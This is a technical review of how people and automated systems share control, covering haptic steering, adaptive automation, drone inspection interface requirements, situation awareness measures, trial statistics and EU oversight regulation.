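*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes a dilemma in averaging the driver's path with the machine's. Giving the two paths roughly equal weight is unsafe. If the machine dominates, it overrides a driver who has made a safe choice, and if the driver dominates, the driver gets no help. Adjusting the weight *a* more cleverly does not solve this, because the averaging itself causes the problem.

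The system can check the blended path for collisions before following it, but *HI-DWA* (2022) notes that only some of the blending methods it reviews include a proper check. The alternative it describes leaves the person in full control until the machine detects a hazard and takes over. Either approach could prevent the collision, but neither establishes which side the driver wants to pass on.

Trautman's remedy is for the machine to keep several safe paths available and choose one that fits what the driver seems to intend. In a simplified version, the machine scores the right-hand path 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4. It multiplies each score by exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance in metres between that path and the point the driver is aiming for. If the driver aims 2 metres left, where the left-hand path lies, that path keeps its score of 0.4. The right-hand path is 4 metres away and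 its score falls to 0.0002, so the car goes left.

The method can also correct a poor choice. If the driver aims only half a metre left, which would hit the crate, the scores are 0.13 for left and 0.03 for right. The car still goes left, but far enough to miss the crate. Trautman offers a mathematical argument and no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works with real drivers, whose first movement of the wheel may not show which way they want to go. The method also cannot correct the driver's choice if the machine has not detected the crate.

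### Feeling the machine through the wheel

The machine can also communicate its intention by applying a force to the steering wheel, which is called haptic shared control. As *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes, the driver feels the machine's torque and adjusts their own, and the sum of the two steers the car. At the crate, a driver who feels the wheel pull to the right can give way or push harder to the left.

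If the driver and the machine applied equal and opposite torques, the car would still go straight ahead. The designer therefore has to keep the machine's torque low enough for any driver to overpower it easily.

There is some evidence that haptic shared control helps when time is short. Pandey cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers faced obstacles 1.4 seconds away. They hit 15.2% of them with haptic shared control and 21.2% when steering alone.

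*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared it with traded control, in which only one party steers at a time. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. On every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle. With traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque got full control, and the automation began to resume control after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

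With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision than with traded control. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but the researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes. The difference in time to collision, which doesn't have this problem, was much smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and the traded control was a basic version without warnings.

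Conflict between the driver's and the machine's torques did not differ significantly between the modes. In both modes, drivers who pushed against the wheel more felt that the car understood them less. Some also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them. Haptic guidance thus seems to work best as a gentle hint about the machine's planned action.

### Evidence that adapting helps

In their 2009 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 16 people supervise a simulated drone and a ground vehicle during five-minute missions. The participants identified targets, guided the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key when they saw an icon move on a map.

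In the manual condition, participants had no help. In the static condition, software that identified the drone's targets came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four map changes. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
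|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive automation did significantly better than static automation on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. However, the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so participants received almost the same help in both conditions. Even if they had performed as well in those 60 missions as in the static ones, and perfectly in the other four, the adaptive average would have been only 3.6 points above the static one. The actual gap was 14.9 points, so most of it must have some other cause, which may be chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that adapting the software to the person helped, although it is good evidence that the software itself did.

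Adaptive automation can also return tasks to the operator. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a flight simulation experiment in which automation monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. Both groups later detected significantly more of the automation's failures. A scheduled period of manual work may therefore keep operators alert without any measurement of their state.

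Johnson pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis. Its effect sizes give the benefit of adaptive automation in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

These numbers deserve little weight. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. Johnson promises in the method section to report statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but the results section does not include them. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a remarkable coincidence for different outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Two studies that Johnson relies on are missing from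 the references, and two of the reference links contain a ChatGPT tag.

The comparison is also too broad. Johnson counts changes made by the user as adaptive, so the averages cannot show whether the system or the person should be in charge. The comparison groups include both static automation and manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. In the 2009 experiment, adaptive automation beat manual work by 35 points on map changes, more than twice its lead over static automation.

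Johnson also ranks triggers based on the operator's state above those based on events, and puts those based on performance last, but gives no figures for the ranking. The paper is more useful as a guide to earlier research and its gaps. None of the studies measured whether operators kept their skills in the long term, and only two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline with adaptive automation.

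### Costs and the requirements they create

An operator who does not notice a reallocation may do a task twice or leave it undone, a form of mode confusion. The interface should announce each change before it happens, with the reason and the new division of tasks, for example "Taking radio messages: six vessels nearby". Pfister cites a proposal by Li and colleagues for preparatory notifications, which let operators shift their attention to a task before they receive it. An announcement may be enough when the system takes a task from the operator, but returning a task requires the operator to take over, so the system should keep doing the task until the operator accepts it.

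Adaptive automation can also switch on and off repeatedly, because its help changes the workload that triggered it. Suppose an officer's workload is 80 out of 100, and the automation switches on above 70, lowers the workload by 25 points, and switches off below 70. The workload falls to 55, so the automation switches off, the workload returns to 80 and the cycle repeats. If each estimate takes 20 seconds, the division of work changes three times a minute.

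The threshold for switching off must therefore be more than 25 points below the one for switching on. With a switch-off threshold of 40, the automation switches off only when the officer's workload without help would be below 65. A minimum dwell time, such as two minutes between automatic changes, also protects against noisy measurements. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* treats this kind of stabilisation as a design choice, alongside the trigger and the amount of work to reallocate. The dwell time should never delay an emergency response or a change the operator requests.

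The system may also misjudge the operator's state. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, cite a 2025 review that found no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces. They also describe a study of 43 factory workers in which models that predicted fatigue from wearable sensors did much worse on demographic groups other than the one they were trained on.

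Like alarms for rare hazards, reports of overload can be mostly false even when the estimate is fairly accurate. If an officer is overloaded 5% of the time, and the system detects 90% of those periods but also reports overload in 10% of the others, about two out of three interventions would take work from someone who is coping. Uncertain estimates should therefore trigger only an offer of help or small, reversible changes, such as delaying minor alerts. The operator should be able to see the estimate, correct it and refuse the change with a single action.

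Measuring an operator's state also means collecting data that an employer could misuse. Pfister gives the example of Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance. An employer could likewise use data from a heart rate sensor introduced to prevent overload as evidence in a dispute about someone's productivity. Pereira and colleagues warn that changing people's tasks based on physiological monitoring, without explaining how, can make them distrust the system and fear for their privacy and jobs.

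The same survey found no publicly documented, validated industrial system that connects live sensing of workers to task allocation and to the workers' own feedback. Workers would be giving up privacy for a benefit that has not been publicly demonstrated in a factory. The interface should show them what the system measures and who can see the data, and the system should delete the raw data once it has made its estimate. Workers also need a right to refuse the monitoring itself. They can exercise that right freely only if the automation remains usable in an adaptable mode without the sensors and managers receive no record of who refused.

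## Writing and testing interface requirements

If a specification requires only that the interface "keep the operator informed" about changes in the automation, no test can show that a design has failed. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that maintaining or improving situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but testers have no single standard way to measure it. A testable requirement states the event, who must respond, what they must do and by when, and what counts as failure.

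### From a goal to a requirement

The US National Academies recommend breaking the work into goals, tasks and subtasks, because measures of human performance are most meaningful at the level of tasks. For a drone that inspects the underside of bridges, a designer would start with tasks such as responding to a tarpaulin that is not on the drone's map, rather than with a list of what each sensor can display.

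Goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley and two co-authors set out in a 2003 book, does this for awareness. The analyst asks experienced operators about their goals, then about the decisions each goal involves, and finally about the information each decision needs. For the drone, part of the result might be:

- Goal: inspect every beam without hitting anything.
- Decision: can the drone pass between the tarpaulin and the bridge pier?
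- Perception: the width of the gap, the wind and the battery charge.
- Comprehension: how much room the drone would have on each side.
- Projection: whether a gust could push it into the tarpaulin, and whether it could still fly home afterwards.

If the gap is 2 metres wide, the drone is 0.8 metres wide and its position may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the guaranteed clearance is only 0.3 metres on each side. If the display shows only the width of the gap, the operator has to calculate the clearance. The requirement should therefore be that the display shows the clearance.

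*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn interviews into written requirements. It recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, so a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Analysts then sort the notes under ten themes, such as directing attention and calibrated trust, and adapt a set of general requirements to the system. When an expert says something vague, such as "my job is to enforce the schedule", the interviewer should ask for an example, because a vague answer usually produces a vague requirement.

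Requirements also have to cover how urgent the information is and whether the operator receives it. *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) discusses a case in a Boeing 727 simulator where a controller told the crew to climb and to "expedite". The captain missed the second instruction, and the first officer repeated it. A drone operator working alone has no colleague to repeat a missed instruction, so an urgent message should stay on the screen until the operator acknowledges it.

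### Interdependence analysis

Task analysis identifies what the operator needs to know, but not who should do each part of the work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) addresses the division of work with a table that lists the subtasks and what each one requires. For every possible division, designers colour one column for the performer and one for each potential helper.

| Colour | Performer | Helper |
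|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For each kind of help they decide to support, designers work out what each party needs to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot that could steer around obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive over or through one. For a person to help, the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before going on, and the answer had to change what the robot did. The robot's designer met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question.

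The same analysis for the drone could look like this:

| Subtask | Drone as performer | Operator as helper | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the obstacle | Yellow: misses thin cables | Yellow: sees some of them on video | Live video with the detected objects marked |
| Judge whether it can pass | Orange: measures the gap but cannot identify a tarpaulin | Orange: recognises that it may flap | A picture and the clearance; a promise to wait; a way to answer |
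| Plan a way round | Green | Green: knows which beams matter most | The planned path before the drone flies it; a way to change it |
| Hold position in gusts | Green | Red: the radio delay is too long | No control for the operator |

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. They automated grasping a hose with a fixed script, which kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. They then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. In five competition runs, the team used 50 scripts and ran half of them without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered each time.

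The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but the result could also reflect the engineers' skill or the robot's walking software, on which the team had also worked hard. The scripting example is better evidence because it shows how engineers can use the table to explain a particular failure. The table's main weakness for cyber-physical systems is that it has no column for time, so it would not show that an operator who can recognise a cable may still be too slow to stop the drone.

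### The design method of Gil and colleagues

Gil, Albert and colleagues, in *Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start later in the process, once designers know that a task needs a person. Their method has six steps, which they apply to a car that hands control to its driver as it approaches a city:

1. List the core actions. The car notifies the driver, the driver confirms, and the car transfers control.
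2. Add feedback, such as a message that the driver is now in control.
3. Add preparatory actions that get the person ready. The car tells the driver to take the wheel, but only if their hands are not already on it.
4. Decide who starts each action and how much attention it should demand. The notification demands a lot, and the status message less.
5. Choose a type of signal or input for each level of attention, such as speech for a demanding message.
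6. Choose the actual device, such as the car's loudspeakers or pressure on the steering wheel.

Designers then test the result on users with a quick prototype in which a hidden person simulates the automation. This lets them find confusing messages before anyone writes the software.

The third step is the most useful addition to interdependence analysis. It requires the system to check the operator's readiness and restore it if necessary. In the drone example, if the operator has another drone's picture open, a preparatory action might bring the right camera view to the front. The fourth step helps keep minor messages from distracting the operator from urgent ones.

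However, none of the six steps sets a deadline or a pass mark. The method also depends on defining the operator's role correctly. Gil and colleagues place their car at Level 3 but require a constantly attentive driver. SAE lets a Level 3 driver look away, and such a driver needs more preparation. An earlier paper, *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2019), tested whether a prototype car behaved as specified. That check is necessary, but a car can follow its specification and still give drivers too little time.

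### One obstacle at three degrees of autonomy

To add the deadlines, suppose the drone flies at speed *v*, brakes at *a*, and has to stop with a margin *m* for wind and position errors. If the operator can first learn of an obstacle at distance *D*, and the radio link adds a total delay *L*, the operator has

(*D* − *v*²/2*a* − *m*)/*v* − *L*

seconds to respond. Let the speed be 4 m/s, the braking 4 m/s², the margin 2 metres and the delay 0.3 seconds. The drone then needs 2 metres to stop, plus the margin.

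In manual flight, a distance sensor warns the pilot of the tarpaulin from 15 metres away. The pilot has 11/4 − 0.3, or about 2.4 seconds, to brake. *Collision Avoidance Interface for Safe Piloting of Unmanned Vehicles* (Solovey, Jackson and Cummings) shows one way to present such a warning. A triangle marks the direction of the obstacle, and arcs grow as it gets closer. Both the triangle and the arcs appear on the navigation control, where the pilot is already looking, rather than at the edge of the screen.

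In supervised flight, the drone follows its route and avoids what it detects, so the dangerous obstacle is now a thin cable that the sensor misses. If the operator can see the cable on the video from 12 metres away, they have 1.7 seconds, with no warning, to notice it and stop the drone. Few designers would want to rely on that. At 2 m/s, the drone stops in half a metre and the operator has about 4.4 seconds, so the interface analysis leads to a speed limit.

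With remote help, the drone flies alone at 4 m/s and contacts an operator only when it needs an answer. Nobody is watching for cables, so the drone has to detect them itself. If its software takes a quarter of a second to detect a cable, the drone must start from at least 5 metres away. When the drone meets the tarpaulin, it stops and sends the operator a request. If it has nine minutes of battery left, needs four to fly home and keeps three in reserve, it can wait two minutes for an answer, including any time the request spends in a queue.

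| | Manual flight with warnings | Supervised flight | Remote help on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Direction and distance of the obstacle, on the navigation control | Live video, the planned path and the objects the drone has detected | The question, a picture, the clearance and the waiting time left |
| Control | Joystick | A stop button that works at once; joystick | Approve a path, choose another or send the drone home |
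| Response time | 2.4 seconds after the warning | 4.4 seconds after the cable becomes visible, at 2 m/s | 2 minutes after the drone asks |
| Fallback | If the link fails, the drone stops and hovers | As for manual flight; propeller guards and a closed area below, in case both miss a cable | The drone flies home by the route it came |
| Pass criterion | 60 pilots each meet one unannounced obstacle, with no collision | 60 operators each meet one undetected cable late in a session, with no collision | 60 operators each give an acceptable answer in time; the drone gets home after all of 300 unanswered requests |

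The last column needs two tests because a good answer from the operator lets the inspection continue, while the fallback keeps the drone safe when no answer comes. A separate test must show that the drone detects cables from 5 metres, since a remote operator cannot make up for a sensor that misses them.

### Operators and failures in a trial

The people in the trial should resemble those who will do the job in their training, age and experience. The drone's own engineers make poor participants because they know where it is likely to fail. Where qualified operators are scarce, researchers can develop a test with novices and then check it with professionals. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) research programme that first ran experiments with novices and then tested formerly licensed operators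 in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the senior member of each crew to keep the sessions similar.

Failures in the trial should be rare and unannounced. An operator who has just stopped the drone short of a cable will look for the next one, so each person provides only one test of an unexpected failure. Later failures are still worth testing, but they show how people perform when they expect one.

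The timing of failures in a test matters because operators' attention changes during a session. In the classic monitoring experiments, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, so a 15-minute demonstration could have missed it. Testers can give half of the operators a failure in the first few minutes and the other half a failure near the end. They should report the two groups separately, since an average could hide a steep decline.

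For each failure, the testers should record whether the operator prevented the collision, how close the drone came to the obstacle and how long the operator took to stop it. They should also record whether the operator then recovered safely, because an operator can stop the drone in time and then steer it backwards into a beam.

A designer cannot assume that more automation will meet a workload limit, or rely on a questionnaire alone to check it. Watkins and colleagues compared automation that acted only with the operator's consent with automation that acted unless the operator stopped it. The second kind gave faster responses in some tasks, but it increased reported workload in some scenarios, especially when the task was simple. Physiological measures such as brain activity also showed effects that the workload ratings did not.

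### The validity of awareness measures

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies. It found 38 measures of situation awareness, most with little evidence of validity or reliability.

SAGAT, the freeze-and-question technique, was the best-supported measure. It detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies. The rate was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended, which implies about 80% in the rest. Common mistakes were asking questions only at the end and adding all the answers into one score. In the main alternative, SPAM, people answer questions while the task continues, and researchers measure how quickly they respond. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, possibly because people can look up the answer or put off the question until they are less busy.

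These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. "Sensitivity" here means that a study found the difference its researchers expected, so the figure depends on those expectations being right and on researchers publishing disappointing results. Endsley, who developed SAGAT, also wrote the main comparison of the two techniques, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which is reasonable given the alternatives, but they found only limited evidence that it gives consistent results.

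Self-ratings usually did not correlate significantly with either technique. Moens and colleagues report that the ratings partly reflect people's confidence and workload, and that success or failure at the task can bias the ratings. A simpler reason is that an operator who never saw the cable does not know they missed it. Self-ratings are still useful for finding operators who are confident but wrong, if the tester can compare the ratings with an objective measure.

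Eye tracking can run continuously and outside a simulator, but it mainly shows what people looked at. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation.

The other review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Awareness scores therefore cannot replace a test of whether operators stop the drone, but they can help explain why operators fail it. If operators hit the cable without seeing it, the designer should improve the picture. If they saw it but stopped too late, the designer should reduce the speed or the delay.

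The two kinds of test can interfere with each other. If testers freeze a session and ask about cables, the operator learns what to look for. Testers can avoid this by asking about many things, freezing some sessions that contain no failure, and not asking about the cable until the operator has dealt with it.

### How few failures a trial can rule out

Suppose operators fail with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

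(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all eight crews in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost one in three. If 60 operators all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 5%, but if half of them face the system failure early and half late, the bound for each group is about 10%. Testing six people ten times each is not equivalent to testing 60 operators, because one inattentive person could account for many of the failures.

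A zero-failure criterion can also reject good designs. A design with a true failure rate of 2% has only about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of completing 60 trials without a failure. A test with more trials could allow a few failures and still establish the same bound. The testers must choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed beforehand, because adding operators until the result looks good makes the bound meaningless.

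Testers can support stronger claims by splitting the risk into parts. Suppose the drone misses a cable in its path at most once in 500 flights, according to flight records, and operators in the trial fail to stop it at most 5% of the time. The collision rate is then at most about 1/500 × 0.05, or one in 10,000 flights. Demonstrating that rate directly would take some 30,000 flights without a collision. The calculation holds only if the cables in the trial are as hard to see as the ones the drone misses in actual flights.

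### The US nuclear review model

NUREG-0711 is the NRC's guidance for reviewing how a plant's designers have dealt with human factors. Its third revision, from 2012, has twelve elements. The first six are programme management, lessons from other plants, the allocation of functions, task analysis, staffing and the identification of critical human actions. The designers then develop the interface, procedures and training, verify and validate the whole, and check that the finished plant matches the design. The last element is monitoring how people perform once the plant is running.

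The model links each display to a task and each task to a function, so a reviewer can find a display that nobody needs or a task that has no display. Near the end, crews operate the complete design in a realistic simulator. The crews should be representative plant staff, such as licensed operators, and should not include the designers. The applicant must also state beforehand which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. This is a good rule for any interface test because it stops a team from choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

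A new plant may have only a handful of crews to test, so the simulator trial cannot establish a low failure rate by itself. The reviewers also rely on the earlier steps, so the quality of the evidence behind the guidance matters. Watkins and colleagues write that much of this evidence comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, or from operating experience, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. The NRC set up the group's simulator programme to fill this gap.

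### Article 14 and the systems it reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely.

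None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Of the products in Annex I, Article 14 applies directly only to those in Section A.

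| Physical system with a high-risk AI safety component | Place in the Act | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas or water supply; road traffic management | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robots and other machinery | Annex I, Section B, since July 2026 | Not directly; equivalent rules are due by 2 August 2028 |
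| Cars, aircraft, drones, marine equipment | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; the rules for each sector must take it into account |

Article 14 therefore does not apply directly to most of the vehicles that people supervise, including the inspection drone and the motorway car. UN vehicle rules govern the car's interface. Aviation law requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) extends that duty to further aviation rules.

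The amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component". According to Orrick, AI that serves only convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people. Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt until someone substantially modifies them. A grid operator that installs an AI system a month before the deadline could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

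### The Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation has its own interface requirements, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. Machines that learn and work with varying autonomy must, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why in a way operators can understand. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alerts them to danger. The function may let the supervisor control the machine only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

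These rules are more specific than Article 14. A wheeled robot that inspects a factory would need roughly what the remote-help column of the drone table lists. But "complete and accurate" still has to be turned into a list of information, and goal-directed task analysis can supply that list.

The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a second conformity assessment, and that the change does not abandon the AI Act's requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* expresses less confidence in the change, because AI increasingly performs safety functions once left to mechanical guards or human judgement. The European Parliament says the change must ensure an equivalent level of health and safety, but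 that will depend on rules the Commission has yet to adopt. A summary from the Northern Ireland Assembly lists risk management, documentation and incident reporting among the obligations these rules must reflect, but not human oversight. The list may be incomplete, but the new rules should name human oversight because it is the obligation that affects the interface most directly.

### Whether effective oversight can be tested

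Testers can turn most of Article 14's abilities into trials. With the supervised drone, they could:

- ask operators to predict which obstacles the drone will miss, to test whether they understand its limits;
- hide a cable from the drone's sensor, to test whether operators detect an anomaly;
- have the drone recommend a gap that is too narrow, to test whether they override bad advice;
- measure where the drone comes to rest after an operator presses stop.

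Automation bias is harder to test for, because the Act only requires that overseers remain aware of it. An operator who understands the bias may still follow bad advice. In the image-classification experiment, warning people about wrong advice barely reduced their errors while they were using the aid. A useful test would therefore count how often operators accept wrong recommendations.

The Act also sets no pass mark, so one manufacturer could call oversight effective when operators catch 60% of failures and another could require 99%. The catch rate means more when supervised operation is compared with the machine running unsupervised. Suppose the drone alone would hit all of 100 hidden cables, and operators prevent 90 of the collisions. They may also stop the drone needlessly or steer it into something it would have avoided. Oversight is effective to the extent that the harm operators prevent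 exceeds the harm they cause, and a trial can measure both.

A trial cannot cover failures that nobody has imagined, or show how an operator will behave after three years without an incident. A manufacturer that claims effective oversight should therefore name the failures, operators and conditions it tested, give the upper bound on the failure rate, and commit to collecting data in use. Orrick reports that the Commission must now ask the European standards bodies for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. The Commission could use this opportunity to require such disclosures and commitments, and the standards could specify the trials and pass marks that Article 14 leaves out.
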